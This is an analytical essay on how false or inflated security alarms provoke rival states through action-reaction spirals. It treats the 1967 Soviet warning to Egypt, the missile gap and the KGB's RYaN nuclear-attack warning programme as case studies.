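A government can choose how to act on an alarm. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, argues that analysts often overlook how a military strategy affects the rival's aims and beliefs. Defensive forces protect A without making B much less secure. Offensive forces may also protect A, but they leave B more exposed. Insecure states are less willing to compromise and more tempted to strike before their position gets worse.

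B's reaction depends largely on whether it thinks A needs those forces. If A could not defend itself without some ability to attack, B may see the new units as necessary. If A could have managed without them, B is more likely to see bad intentions, although it might also suppose that A wants something to trade away in arms-control talks. An inflated alarm makes B more likely to misjudge A's intentions, because A's leaders think they need forces that B, which knows its own plans, considers excessive.

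Glaser's notes describe an American case in which supporters of MIRVs (missiles that carry several warheads for separate targets) exaggerated Soviet progress with the same technology to strengthen their argument. The Soviets did see the American missiles as a greater threat.

B's reaction can also outlast A's deployment. Glaser points out that a rival's policy may change because power has passed from one domestic faction to another, not because its leaders have learned anything. If A's troops help B's hardliners win control of the government, withdrawing the troops will not remove them from power.

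### The case for deterrence

A supporter of the deterrence model would object that this argument assumes the wrong kind of rival. In Glaser's account, the deterrence model assumes a highly expansionist rival that shares few interests with the defender and knows that the defender has no aggressive aims. It also assumes that the rival judges the defender's resolve on one issue by how the defender acts on others.

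If B knows that A will not attack it, A's deployment cannot frighten B and can only increase what B would lose by attacking. Perle's argument for arming when in doubt would then hold, since an inflated alarm would cost A money without making B more hostile.

Suppose A still answers each unit of reported hostility with 0.7 of a unit, but B becomes 0.7 of a unit less hostile for each unit it receives. The loop gain is then −0.49, and by the formula for induced tension in the previous section, a standing exaggeration of 10 lowers B's hostility by 3.3. The warnings would look even more exaggerated than they were, because they had helped to restrain B.

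B may also become more hostile after A acts, but for other reasons. An expansionist government prepares on its own timetable, so if the adviser raises the alarm early, most of those preparations will come after A's deployment and look like a reply to it. NATO reinforced eastern Europe after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and its measures included a task force able to deploy within 72 hours (Blankenship 2022, *Will NATO Military Exercises Deter Russian Expansion?*). Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The order of events does not show that NATO provoked the invasion, and the annexation is evidence that some of Russia's hostility predated the reinforcements. The invasion also does not show that the reinforcements failed to deter an attack on NATO, since Ukraine was not a member.

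Baliga and Sjöström treat the version of their game with strategic complements as a simplified picture of fear spirals like the one before 1914, and the version with strategic substitutes as a simplified picture of conflicts like the Second World War, when a lack of deterrence emboldened Hitler. In the second case, a warning in the mid-1930s that exaggerated German intentions might have done more good than an accurate one.

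This argument is strong when its assumptions hold, but an inflated alarm gives A's leaders poor grounds for thinking that they do, because the adviser has exaggerated how expansionist B is. Evidence of expansion does not settle the matter either. According to Glaser, showing that Germany wanted to expand before 1914 does not refute the spiral model unless one also shows that insecurity was not the reason.

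He adds that both models neglect states that are greedy and insecure at once. Firmness can restrain such a state's ambitions while increasing its fears. If B is like this, its behaviour after A's deployment will combine the two effects, so a small overall change could conceal a large amount of induced tension.

### Do states answer in kind?

Political scientists use event data to find out whether real rivals behave like complements or substitutes. Software records from news reports who did what to whom on which day, and researchers add up the conflict and cooperation between each pair of governments. They can then test whether one side's actions help predict the other's next actions, after allowing for what the other was already doing.

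Goldstein and Pevehouse (1997), in *Reciprocity, Bullying, and International Cooperation*, built weekly series of this kind for the Bosnian war of 1992 to 1995. They looked for reciprocity, in which a party answers hostility with hostility and cooperation with cooperation, and for "bullying", in which a party becomes more hostile when the other cooperates and backs off when the other is tough. They found both in the same war. A single loop gain for the whole war would therefore have been misleading, because the sign of the reaction depended on who was responding to whom.

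Reciprocity seems to be the more common pattern. *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97* (Goldstein, Pevehouse and colleagues, 2001) examined 12 pairs of governments or groups in two periods, 1979–90 and 1991–95. It found reciprocity in nearly all the pairs with a sustained conflict and in most of the others. But reciprocity did not predict whether a pair became more hostile or more cooperative over the long term. We would expect this if the loop gain were usually positive but below 1, so that a disturbance drew responses that then faded. We would also expect it if slower causes, such as a change of government, set the long-term level of hostility.

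One side in a conflict can also react strongly while the other doesn't react at all. Baliga and Sjöström cite Jaeger and Paserman's finding that Palestinian violence led to more Israeli violence, while Israeli violence had no effect on Palestinian violence or perhaps deterred it. Loop gain is the product of the two reactions, so if either is zero, the gain is zero. An auditor who measured only A's reaction to B could easily conclude, wrongly, that there was a spiral.

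States may not respond to small provocations. Lebovic (2003), in *The Limits of Reciprocity*, used event data from 1948 into the 1970s to estimate how much hostility the United States and the Soviet Union would tolerate before they were likely to retaliate. With such a threshold, the loop gain is close to zero for a minor deployment and much higher for a large one. Loop gain measured in quiet years would then be a poor guide to what happens when a frightened government mobilises.

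### Do military exercises provoke?

Joint military exercises, like the deployments in the State A example, are described as defensive but look threatening to the other side. The United States and South Korea have held them regularly since 1976, and North Korea has repeatedly called them rehearsals for war. Researchers disagree about whether the exercises change North Korea's behaviour.

*War Games* (D'Orazio 2012) compared weeks near an exercise with other weeks from 1998 to 2010. Software had collected reports of North Korean threats, protests, shows of force and attacks from the news, and D'Orazio sorted these events into verbal and material conflict towards the United States and towards South Korea. For each of the four series, he estimated the change in the two weeks before an exercise, during it, and in the two weeks after it.

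Only two of the twelve estimates showed a statistically significant increase. Material conflict towards the United States was about 59 per cent higher during exercises, and towards South Korea it was about 71 per cent higher in the two weeks before them. D'Orazio used a 10 per cent significance level, at which twelve tests would produce about one significant result by chance. He concluded that North Korea does not systematically escalate. In his view, it does react to exercises, but it reacts aggressively to so many things that the weeks around an exercise do not stand out.

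The other estimates do not show that the reaction is zero. For material conflict towards South Korea during an exercise, the 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of 12 per cent to a rise of 80 per cent. Comparing exercise weeks with ordinary weeks also cannot detect any year-round increase in North Korean hostility that decades of exercises may have caused, because it would be present in both.

Bernhardt and Sukin (2021), in *Joint Military Exercises and Crisis Dynamics on the Korean Peninsula*, reached the opposite conclusion using new data on exercises and on North Korean behaviour, including missile and nuclear tests. They found that North Korea systematically responds to exercises with aggression, and more strongly to those that pose a more serious threat.

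The two studies' findings are closer than their conclusions suggest. D'Orazio separated exercises that moved real forces, or were held in response to a North Korean act, from those that relied mainly on computer simulation. Both significant increases came from the first, more intense group. Material conflict towards the United States was more than double its usual level during those exercises and hardly changed during the others. He considered the evidence for a general difference between the groups inconclusive, but it points in the same direction as Bernhardt and Sukin's result.

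Other studies have found that North Korea's behaviour depends more on its own recent record. *Why Does North Korea Engage in Provocations?* reports no significant correlation between provocations and supposed triggers such as exercises, United Nations resolutions or high-level American visits. The clearest predictor of a provocation was another recent one. A study by CSIS, an American think tank, found that North Korea stayed restrained during and after exercises if its relations with the United States had been good beforehand, and was more likely to be belligerent if they had been bad. The CSIS study also found that provocations became more frequent and more intense from January 2009, soon after the outside world had confirmation of Kim Jong-il's stroke. That timing suggests a domestic cause, which would count as exogenous tension.

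Worldwide data for 1973 to 2003 suggest that joint exercises do not escalate conflict overall either. Exercises between formal allies appear to reduce the risk of escalation, perhaps because an alliance restrains its members as well as deterring their rivals.

These results suggest that B usually reacts little to a routine exercise, which would keep the loop gain low. They may not apply to a deployment that follows a false alarm. States normally announce exercises in advance, so the other side knows roughly what is coming and when it will end, whereas A's units arrive at the border without notice and B doesn't know when they will leave. D'Orazio's data include only four exercises that the United States and South Korea held in response to a North Korean act, too few for him to test separately. The CSIS finding is another reason for caution, because the rival seems to react most when relations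 are already bad, which is also when leaders are most likely to believe an alarm.

### Can people see the other side's fear?

The other half of loop gain is A's own reaction, which would be weaker if A's leaders understood that B might be afraid of them. In *Perspective Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking*, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) tested this idea in survey experiments on ordinary citizens in the United States and China, prompting some respondents to consider the other country's point of view. The effect depended on what people already believed about that country, so the exercise did not reliably make them more conciliatory. Someone who thinks the rival is aggressive may consider its point of view and imagine aggressive plans.

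Bell and Quek also reminded American and Chinese respondents of things that scholars expect to ease the security dilemma: that defensive weapons can be distinguished from offensive ones, that the two economies depend on each other, that both countries have nuclear weapons, and that each side's fear feeds the other's. None of these reminders easily reduced the respondents' sense of threat. A sentence in a survey is a weak treatment, and leaders know more than the public does. Still, the result gives little reason to hope that A's leaders would calm down if someone explained the spiral model to them. Abbe (2026), in a monograph on how Americans and Chinese perceive each other, also warns that perspective-taking has risks as a remedy for misperception.

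Power may make the problem worse by making a state react more to an alarm, even though a strong state has less to fear than a weak one. *The Damocles Delusion* finds that people with a stronger sense of their state's power perceive greater threats, apparently because they rely more on intuition. The evidence comes from experiments in the United States and China, a survey of Russian elites and the language of American officials during the Cold War.

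Discussion among advisers does not necessarily correct a first impression. In a large experiment by Kertzer and co-authors, groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did and revised them less when new information arrived. Resolve is willingness to stand firm, not hostility, and a high estimate of it might make leaders more cautious. But if groups treat estimates of hostility in the same way, a cabinet that has heard a false alarm would be slower to abandon it than a leader deciding alone.

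## What happened when governments acted on false alarms?

In May 1967, the Soviet Union told Egypt that Israel was massing troops to attack Syria. The report was false, and Egypt's chief of staff found no sign of the troops when he went to look. Egypt still moved its army towards Israel and closed a strait to Israeli ships, and on 5 June Israel attacked. Egypt corresponds to State A in the earlier example, Israel to State B and the Soviet Union to the adviser.

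### The border before the warning

Syria and Israel were already close to fighting. After a coup in February 1966, Syria's new government backed Palestinian raids into Israel, and the Israelis struck back. In January 1967, United Nations observers reported a threatening build-up on both sides of the line. On 7 April, a border clash grew into an air battle in which Israel shot down six Syrian fighters, two of them over Damascus. *The Six Day War*, Siman-Tov and Even's study of Israeli intelligence before the war, reports that Yitzhak Rabin, Israel's chief of staff, described the aim as harming the Syrian regime and perhaps toppling it.

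The raids continued. By 10 May the CIA had counted 14 incidents since the air battle, its director wrote soon after the war (Helms, in *Draft Briefing by Director of Central Intelligence Helms*). On 11 May Aharon Yariv, the head of Israeli military intelligence, told reporters that if the raids went on, Israel would take limited military action to bring down the Syrian regime or to make Egypt restrain it. The next day Prime Minister Levi Eshkol warned publicly that Israel might have to punish Syria.

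It was therefore reasonable to expect some kind of Israeli attack on Syria. Parker (1992), who had been political counsellor at the American embassy in Cairo, notes in *The June War* that Western correspondents in Israel expected one too. A general war seemed much less likely. Israeli intelligence did not expect one before 1970, partly because Egypt was fighting in Yemen. Egyptian planners had reported in December 1966 that their army would not be ready to fight Israel while a third of it was in Yemen.

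The Soviet Union had raised the same alarm before. In October 1966 it accused Israel of concentrating troops on the Syrian border, and a UN investigation did not support the charge. In early November Egypt and Syria signed a defence pact. The CIA's *Soviet Policy and the 1967 Arab-Israeli War* (1970) infers from the timing that the false report may have encouraged them to sign. According to Parker, Egypt made clear that it would honour the pact only if Israel launched a full-scale attack on Syria, not a reprisal raid. A warning that exaggerated a likely raid into an invasion would therefore draw Egypt in.

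### From the warning to the war

On 13 May, Soviet officials passed the new warning to Egypt through at least three channels. They told Anwar Sadat, the speaker of the Egyptian parliament, during a stopover in Moscow, and told Egyptian intelligence and the foreign ministry in Cairo. According to Elbahtimy, in *Did the Soviet Union Deliberately Instigate the 1967 War*, they described a force of about 11 brigades. All three reports came from one government, though they may have looked like corroboration. In a message that the CIA later quoted, the Soviets said the attack would come between 17 and 21 May, and advised Egypt to be prepared but to stay calm and not be drawn into fighting.

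On 14 May, Egypt put its forces on alert and began moving troops into Sinai, the desert between the Suez Canal and Israel. In his battle order, Amer, the commander of the armed forces, cited "huge Israeli troop concentrations" on Syria's border and accused Israel of planning to overthrow the Syrian government (*Egypt's Statement on Troop Movements into Sinai*, 1967). But Israel did not call up its reserves until after Egypt's build-up had begun.

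The same day, General Muhammad Fawzi, the Egyptian chief of staff, went to Damascus to coordinate with the Syrians. He found no Israeli troop concentrations, and the Syrian army was not even on the alert one would expect if Syria thought it was about to be invaded. Fawzi reported this to Amer on 15 May. Karsh (2017) writes in *An Inevitable Conflict* that Egyptian military intelligence came to the same conclusion.

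On the evening of 16 May, Fawzi asked the UN Emergency Force, which had stood between Egypt and Israel since the war of 1956, to leave its posts along the border. The State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes U Thant, the UN secretary-general, as replying that only Egypt's government could make such a request, and that if it did, he would withdraw the whole force from Sinai and Gaza. The government made the request on 18 May, and U Thant agreed the next day. Egypt thus gained control of Sharm el-Sheikh, which overlooks the Strait of Tiran, the route to Israel's southern port of Eilat. Also on 19 May, U Thant told the Security Council that UN observers had confirmed there were no troop concentrations on either side of the Israeli-Syrian line.

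Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, told his cabinet on 21 May that the chance of war was now fifty-fifty and that closing the strait would make it certain. He announced the closure the next day, although Israel had said it would treat interference with its shipping there as an act of aggression.

Israeli intelligence had not worried about the original report, because it had heard similar claims before and knew that Israel had no such plan. Its view of Egypt then changed, according to Siman-Tov and Even.

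| Date | Action by Egypt or its allies | Israeli assessment or response |
|---|---|---|
| 14–18 May | Egyptian troops enter Sinai | Intelligence thinks they are there for defence and deterrence |
| 19 May | The UN force begins to leave | Intelligence thinks Egypt is ready for escalation, and Rabin calls for full preparations for war |
| 22–23 May | Nasser closes the strait | The army and the public see it as a declaration of war |
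| 28 May | The build-up in Sinai continues | Yariv says Nasser is willing to attack |
| 30–31 May | Jordan signs a defence pact with Egypt | Intelligence concludes that waiting will not help Israel |
| 4 June | Egyptian commandos are in Jordan and Iraqi troops are on their way | The government votes to attack |

On 19 May 1967, Rabin told his generals that they had finished with the question of intentions and were now working on possibilities. From then on, Israel prepared for what Egypt's estimated 50,000 to 80,000 troops in Sinai could do, whatever the reason for sending them there. McNamara defended the same planning rule that year.

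On 27 May, the Soviet Union told Washington that an Israeli attack was imminent and asked the Americans to prevent it, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Israel*. This warning was close to the truth. The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Israel to the Department of State*, sent at about the same time, describes Israeli officers pressing very hard for permission to strike first, and officials who feared that a surprise Egyptian air raid would knock out their airfields. Parker adds that Israel would have gone to war a week earlier if the United States had not held it back. The Soviet warning of 13 May had been false, but in the two weeks between the warnings Egypt had acted on it and Israel had reacted to Egypt.

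On the morning of 5 June, Israeli aircraft destroyed about 80 per cent of the warplanes of Egypt, Syria and Jordan on the ground. Within six days Israel held Sinai, the Gaza Strip, the West Bank and the Golan Heights. Its ground attack on Syria, which the Soviets had predicted, began on 9 June. Someone who checked only whether Israel had invaded Syria would judge the warning of 13 May correct but about three weeks early.

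### Why the alarm outlived its refutation

Egypt could easily have backed down. Parker points out that on 15 or 16 May it could have announced that its deployment had deterred Israel from attacking Syria, taken the credit, and withdrawn its troops, without anyone having to admit that the report was wrong.

Fawzi came to think that his superiors wanted a confrontation anyway. In his memoirs, he recalls that Amer showed no reaction to the news that there were no Israeli troop concentrations. From then on, Fawzi suspected that the reported concentrations were not the only or the main reason for the deployment. He also writes that before 1967 both Nasser and Amer had told him they wanted to use any suitable crisis to get rid of the UN force.

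Nasser gave conflicting accounts of whether he had a plan before 13 May. On 22 May he told air force officers that there had been none. Four days later he told trade unionists that he had been waiting for the right time to carry out a plan, and that it came when Israel threatened Syria. By then he was enjoying a great success and had a reason to make improvised decisions sound planned. Fawzi's account also needs caution, because he was writing after a defeat for which Nasser had blamed Amer.

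If Fawzi was right, leaders can act on a false alarm even when they do not believe it. A government that wants to expel a UN force may still need a reason that its public and allies will accept, and the Soviet report provided one. The resulting tension would not have arisen without the alarm, but correcting the facts would not reduce it.

Karsh accepts that Nasser briefly believed the report. He thinks Nasser kept escalating even after he knew Syria was in no danger, because the crisis was restoring his position as leader of the Arab world. Jordan and Saudi Arabia had been mocking him for hiding behind the UN. The first moves into Sinai silenced them, and withdrawing would have brought the mockery back.

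Many of the denials also came from governments that Nasser distrusted. Eshkol invited the Soviet ambassador to inspect the border, but the ambassador did not take up the offer, as Eshkol complained in a letter to the Soviet premier (Kosygin and Eshkol, in *The Six-Day War*). The United States denied the report too, but Nasser had believed since at least 1966 that the Americans were trying to have him assassinated. Distrust cannot be the whole explanation, since Egypt's own officers also found nothing.

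Fawzi's inspection also left open whether Israel would attack Syria, even though it showed that the 11 brigades were not there. According to Helms, Yariv was still hinting to the American defence attaché on 16 May that Israel might launch air strikes if the raids killed anyone. Someone who had believed the Soviet report could accept that it was wrong about the brigades and still expect an attack.

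### Was the Soviet warning an error or a plan?

In 1990, Soviet officials told Parker that the report had really existed in their intelligence system. They said that nobody had evaluated it properly, and that senior people had believed it because it fitted their view of Israel and had passed it to Egypt as a friendly gesture. Parker calls this a defence of incompetence and finds it at least as plausible as a conspiracy.

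The CIA thought it more likely that the Soviets disbelieved the report or had made it up. The Soviets may have been trying to prevent a war, hoping that an Egyptian commitment to Syria would deter Israel or that fear of an invasion would make the Syrians more careful. After the war, Yariv came to a similar view. He thought the Soviets had wanted Egypt to put pressure on Israel and had then lost control.

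A bolder theory is that Moscow wanted a war. Ginor and Remez, in *New evidence of the USSR involvement in the Six Day War*, argue that the Soviets and their Arab allies set out to provoke Israel into striking first, which would have let Soviet forces intervene against the "aggressor" and destroy Israel's nuclear programme before it produced a usable weapon.

Part of the dispute is about a secret speech that the Soviet leader gave to his party's Central Committee after the war. In that speech, *On Soviet Policy following the Israeli Aggression in the Middle East*, Brezhnev (1967) said that the Politburo had decided to warn Egypt and Syria after receiving reports of a planned Israeli attack. The Wilson Center's *New Evidence on the Origins of the 1967 Arab-Israeli War* describes how two scholars drew opposite conclusions from versions of the speech. Ginor argues that because the Politburo made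 the decision, the warning could not have been one official's blunder. Bar-Noi (2003), in *The Soviet Union And The Six-Day War*, concludes that Moscow miscalculated and could not control its allies.

The speech shows that the warning was official policy, but not that the Politburo knew it was false. Brezhnev was still presenting it as true. He also complained that Nasser had closed the strait without telling Moscow first, although a leader explaining a disaster to his own party had reason to blame someone else. Other specialists remain unpersuaded by Ginor and Remez. *The Soviet Union and the June 1967 Six Day War*, a volume edited by Yaacov Ro'i and Boris Morozov, argues that the Soviet Union did not intend to start a war, according to the Wilson Center.

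Egyptian records also count against the theory. Elbahtimy used minutes of talks in Moscow from 25 to 28 May, and interviews and memoirs of people who were there. Premier Alexei Kosygin told the Egyptian war minister, Shams Badran, "what you achieved is enough". A Soviet deputy foreign minister privately pleaded with the Egyptians not to start a war, and the Soviets were reluctant to supply the weapons Egypt asked for.

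A false warning had reached Cairo through three channels. The Soviets advised Badran to be careful, but as he was leaving, their defence minister told him not to worry about the Americans. The advice was garbled by the time it reached Cairo, and Nasser then announced that Moscow would let no country intervene. Egypt's ambassador to Moscow later said that Badran had misunderstood how much help the Soviets were offering.

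The Soviets' caution in late May is hard to reconcile with a plan for war, because a government with such a plan would have had little reason to tell Egypt to stop. But it does not show what they wanted on 13 May. They might have hoped for a limited show of force and become alarmed when Nasser went further.

### How much of the war did the report cause?

Karsh argues that the Arab states' refusal to accept Israel's existence made another war "a foregone conclusion". The United Nations' *Report by the Secretary-General* (1967), written during the crisis, also traces the crisis to the continuing Arab-Israeli conflict. But Siman-Tov and Even doubt the war would have broken out if the governments involved had had accurate intelligence.

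These views are partly compatible. Karsh agrees that the Soviet warning triggered the escalation of May 1967, but he is mainly explaining why war would break out at some point. An auditor would want to know how hostile Israel was to Egypt on 13 May and how much of the later increase in hostility depended on the warning.

The best evidence that Egypt's actions induced Israel's hostility is that the hostility grew after them. Israel had not mobilised against Egypt before Egypt sent troops into Sinai, and Israeli intelligence at first thought the deployment was defensive. Israel's alarm then rose with each new Egyptian step. The deployment alone need not have led to war, since Egypt had also sent its army into Sinai in 1960 and both sides had eventually stood down.

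Historians disagree about whether Israel attacked out of fear. *The Notion of a "Pre-emptive War"* (Kurtulus 2007) argues that a pre-emptive war requires an acute crisis, vulnerable offensive weapons and a rough balance of offensive strength, and that the circumstances of 1967 did not meet all of these conditions. The CIA expected Israel to defeat any combination of Arab states. Even if Israel's leaders saw an opportunity as well as a danger, Egypt's troops and blockade created both.

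There is strong evidence that the Soviet report led Egypt to enter Sinai, because Amer cited it as the reason in his order. The evidence that it caused Egypt's later actions is weaker. By the time Nasser closed the strait a week later, several sources had told him that the brigades did not exist, so his own ambitions must explain more of that decision.

The history of earlier false reports also suggests that this one could not have caused the war alone. The Soviet Union had made similar false claims in October 1966 and February 1967, and Egypt had not sent its army into Sinai after either one. By May 1967, there had been an air battle over Damascus, Israel had made a series of threats, and Nasser's Arab rivals were taunting him. Even without the false report, Israel might soon have raided Syria, and a true report could then have started a similar crisis. Israeli intelligence had predicted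 two years earlier that such a strike would probably force Egypt to act to protect its reputation.

### The missile gap

The American alarm over a "missile gap" developed more slowly, from 1957 to 1961. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. American intelligence soon warned that the Soviet Union might have as many as 500 such missiles by the early 1960s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting about mass production, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in the 1960 presidential election. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians now usually estimate that four were operational.

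The early estimates had some basis, because the Soviets had tested an intercontinental missile and the United States could not yet count how many they had deployed. But the evidence was also consistent with lower figures. By 1960 the US Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, was giving much higher estimates than the Army and Navy.

The United States then built far more missiles than the Soviet Union had. By 1967 it had 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 54 larger Titans in silos, and 656 missiles on submarines. In *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara explained this as insurance, because in 1961 the United States had no evidence that the Soviets planned to build as many missiles as they could, but could not rule this out. He said it would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. He added that the Soviet build-up of the 1960s was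 partly a reaction to the American one.

McNamara had run the American build-up, so his admission carries weight. But he was also arguing against a large missile-defence system, and the claim that American weapons provoked Soviet ones helped his case. The insurance he described was against a future Soviet build-up, not the gap that Kennedy had campaigned on. Kennedy sped up the missile programmes in early 1961, while the size of the Soviet force was still in dispute. But his administration settled on 1,000 Minutemen well after the estimate had collapsed, under pressure from an air force that wanted many more. The missile gap therefore explains some of the American build-up, but nobody can say how much.

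The Soviet reaction is just as hard to isolate. The Soviet Union overtook the United States in intercontinental missiles around 1970, which is consistent with a response to the American lead. But its leaders would also have built more missiles if they had simply wanted equality, or if they had resolved never to back down again after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

Even correcting the alarm may have increased the danger. In October 1961, the American deputy defense secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, publicly announced how far ahead the United States was. Khrushchev then knew that his bluff had failed, and some historians count this among his reasons for sending missiles to Cuba.

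The strategist Albert Wohlstetter attacked the action-reaction account in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974). He compared American defense secretaries' forecasts of Soviet forces since the early 1960s with what the Soviets later deployed, and found that most forecasts were too low. He also showed that American spending on strategic forces had fallen. If the Americans were underestimating their rival and spending less, exaggerated fears could hardly have been driving an arms race.

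The low forecasts Wohlstetter examined are a strong objection to the idea that the United States always overestimated the Soviet threat. They do not refute the claim about the missile gap, because they begin after the gap had disappeared. Analysts who overlooked how the Soviets would react to the United States would have forecast too low, but so would analysts who missed a large build-up that the Soviets had planned all along. We therefore cannot tell from the errors which explanation is correct.

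### An alarm planted on purpose

In both earlier cases, it is uncertain how far anyone deliberately exaggerated the threat. During the Cold War, however, American agencies used double agents to feed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological weapons. The former diplomat and intelligence analyst Raymond Garthoff suggested in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) that this may have spurred the Soviet Union's own programmes. If so, the deception made the United States less safe.

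In this case, the link between the alarm and the reaction is weak. Soviet work on biological weapons began in the 1920s, so the disinformation cannot have started it. But the programme grew enormously in the 1970s, after President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969. The false reports might have led Soviet leaders to doubt his sincerity, but the leaders might equally have doubted any American promise, and advances in genetics were making such weapons more attractive anyway. To prove Garthoff's suggestion, a historian would need to find a Soviet decision based on the planted information, but the archives on the programme remain largely closed.

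Of the three cases, 1967 best supports the claim that an alarm changed the real level of threat, because Amer cited the alarm in his order and Israel's assessments changed after Egypt acted on it. For the missile gap, the claim is plausible, but how much the alarm contributed to each side's build-up is unknown. The disinformation case offers only a possible motive for a programme that already existed.

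## What does the KGB's search for signs of nuclear attack show?

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told its senior officers that the new American administration was preparing for war and might strike first with nuclear weapons. The KGB set up a programme called RYaN (from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack") to spot the preparations in time. The United States never intended such an attack, but RYaN was still producing monthly reports in April 1989. Officers abroad worked through checklists, and the KGB wanted a computer to combine the results, so RYaN is the closest precedent for a partly mechanical threat adviser. The Soviet Union corresponds to State A and the United States to State B.

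### A checklist for nuclear war

The KGB assumed that a government could not prepare for nuclear war without leaving traces in everyday life. *Forecasting Nuclear War* (Schaefer, Jones and Fischer) describes the instructions sent to its London station in February 1983, which listed seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones. Officers had to find out where officials would shelter, check the stocks in blood banks, and watch the heads of churches and banks and the people who would decide on a launch.

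By the mid-1980s the KGB had a catalogue of 292 indicators, covering politics, the military, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. They included unusually full car parks at the White House, officials suddenly leaving a reception together, and the mass slaughter of livestock. In 1984 the KGB created 300 posts for the programme and a new division of 50 officers to coordinate it. The Stasi, East Germany's security service, reported that it could cover 226 of the indicators to some degree.

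Many of the indicators were sensible. RYaN's watchers found out about the aircraft from which an American president would command a nuclear war, for example. But a list this long will produce signs of danger even in peacetime. Suppose each indicator had a 2 per cent chance of appearing for an innocent reason in any given month, independently of the others. About six would appear in an average month, and only 0.3 per cent of months would have none. Analysts in Moscow would have needed to know that six was normal. Schaefer and colleagues found no sign that the KGB or the Stasi had ranked the indicators, weighted them numerically or decided how many would amount to a warning.

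### The circle between Moscow and London

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence, called RYaN "a vicious circle of intelligence collection and assessment". Officers abroad had to report alarming information even if they doubted it. The reports frightened headquarters, which then demanded more.

*The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a once top-secret report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, describes messages the KGB's London station sent to Moscow. In March 1984 the station sent a top-priority cable about a cruise-missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in England, which its officers had read about in a British newspaper. That same month a junior officer heard a BBC report on cruise missiles and sent a second urgent message. The station also passed on a story about a local campaign for blood donors, which Moscow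 praised as especially interesting.

KGB stations did not usually name their sources in such reports, so a newspaper story could reach Moscow looking like secret intelligence. A similar loop misled American analysts about Iraq, but the KGB also praised officers who found something. According to the Board, none of the London officers who worked on RYaN's political reporting thought an attack was close, and two of them told their chief that Moscow was wrong. The station still sent alarming reports to satisfy the demand. The evidence for an alarm can therefore grow even when the people supplying it do not believe the alarm is justified.

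RYaN required the KGB's London station to report every two weeks, even if it had found nothing. These reports could have slowed the cycle of alarm by showing Moscow how often its officers found no signs of an attack. But the station often failed to send them, and Moscow had to send reminders.

Soviet and East German documents confirm that the programme and its checklists existed. The account of how the KGB's London station filled in the checklists comes mostly from Gordievsky. It covers only that station and does not show how much the reports frightened Soviet leaders.

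### The computer that measured weakness

The Board also described a computer model that the KGB developed in the mid-1970s to measure the "correlation of forces", the Soviet term for the overall balance of strength. It contained 40,000 weighted elements, based on the military, political and economic factors that the Soviets thought were decisive in the Second World War. About 200 employees kept it up to date, partly with secret data on the Soviet economy.

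The model gave the United States a fixed score of 100. Its designers believed the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60 and have a comfortable margin at 70. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45. If it fell below the critical level of 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security.

This calculation did not measure American leaders' intentions. The KGB's analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it became decisively stronger, and they used the model to estimate how much stronger it was. The Soviet score would have dropped from 45 to 40 if American power had grown by an eighth while Soviet power stayed the same, even if all the growth had been economic. The figure of 45 may have been about right. The analysts exaggerated the threat by assuming that a weaker Soviet Union was likely to be attacked,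 and better data on the two countries' strength could not have corrected that assumption.

Arming would not necessarily have improved the score either. In 1983 the Soviet Union bought 5 to 10 per cent more military equipment, apparently by producing fewer civilian goods. A model that counted both military and economic strength could have recorded a gain in one and a loss in the other.

It is unclear how far Soviet leaders relied on the model. The Politburo, the committee that ran the country, received monthly reports from it. The Board suspected that these reports carried weight because nearly all the top leaders had trained as engineers. It also passed on a claim, with the source blacked out, that the Soviet Union would attack within weeks of the score falling below 40. But the Board found no apparent link between the model and military plans, and no evidence that the Politburo had made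 contingency plans based on the results.

The historian Simon Miles doubts that RYaN's computer analysis could have guided anyone in 1983. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), he uses East German and other Warsaw Pact records to argue that RYaN was still a research project. In October 1983 Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, told the Stasi that the central decisions about it had not yet been made. Markus Wolf, who ran the Stasi's foreign intelligence, considered RYaN a waste of time. A senior Soviet party official pointed out in 1985 that American computers had mistaken geese and forest fires for Soviet attacks, and thought people should be just as sceptical of Soviet systems.

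These records are about a system for processing warning signs, while the Board described a model that compared national strength, so the two may have been separate projects. Gordievsky said the large computer model was in the defence ministry, not the KGB. Officers could also collect reports by hand while the computer system was unfinished, as those in London were already doing in 1983.

Andropov may not have fully believed his own warning, and the alarm behind RYaN may have been partly manufactured. Two months after the 1981 conference, he told the head of the Stasi that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one, though he added that he might be wrong. In a memorandum later published by the State Department, American intelligence analysts suggested that the KGB had manipulated perceptions of the threat to win the army's support for Andropov, who became Soviet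 leader in November 1982.

Benjamin Fischer's study for the CIA (1997) concluded that genuine fear was closer to the truth than disinformation. Fischer later admitted that the stark tone of Gordievsky's accounts and documents had mesmerised him. In his essay for *Forecasting Nuclear War*, he still thought the fear was real, though he described the Soviets as nervous "but not to the point of shaking in their boots".

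### Did the Soviet Union mistake an exercise for an attack?

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, a yearly exercise in which its headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. In September the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and new American missiles were about to arrive in West Germany. Around the time of the exercise, Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert. Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders feared a real attack.

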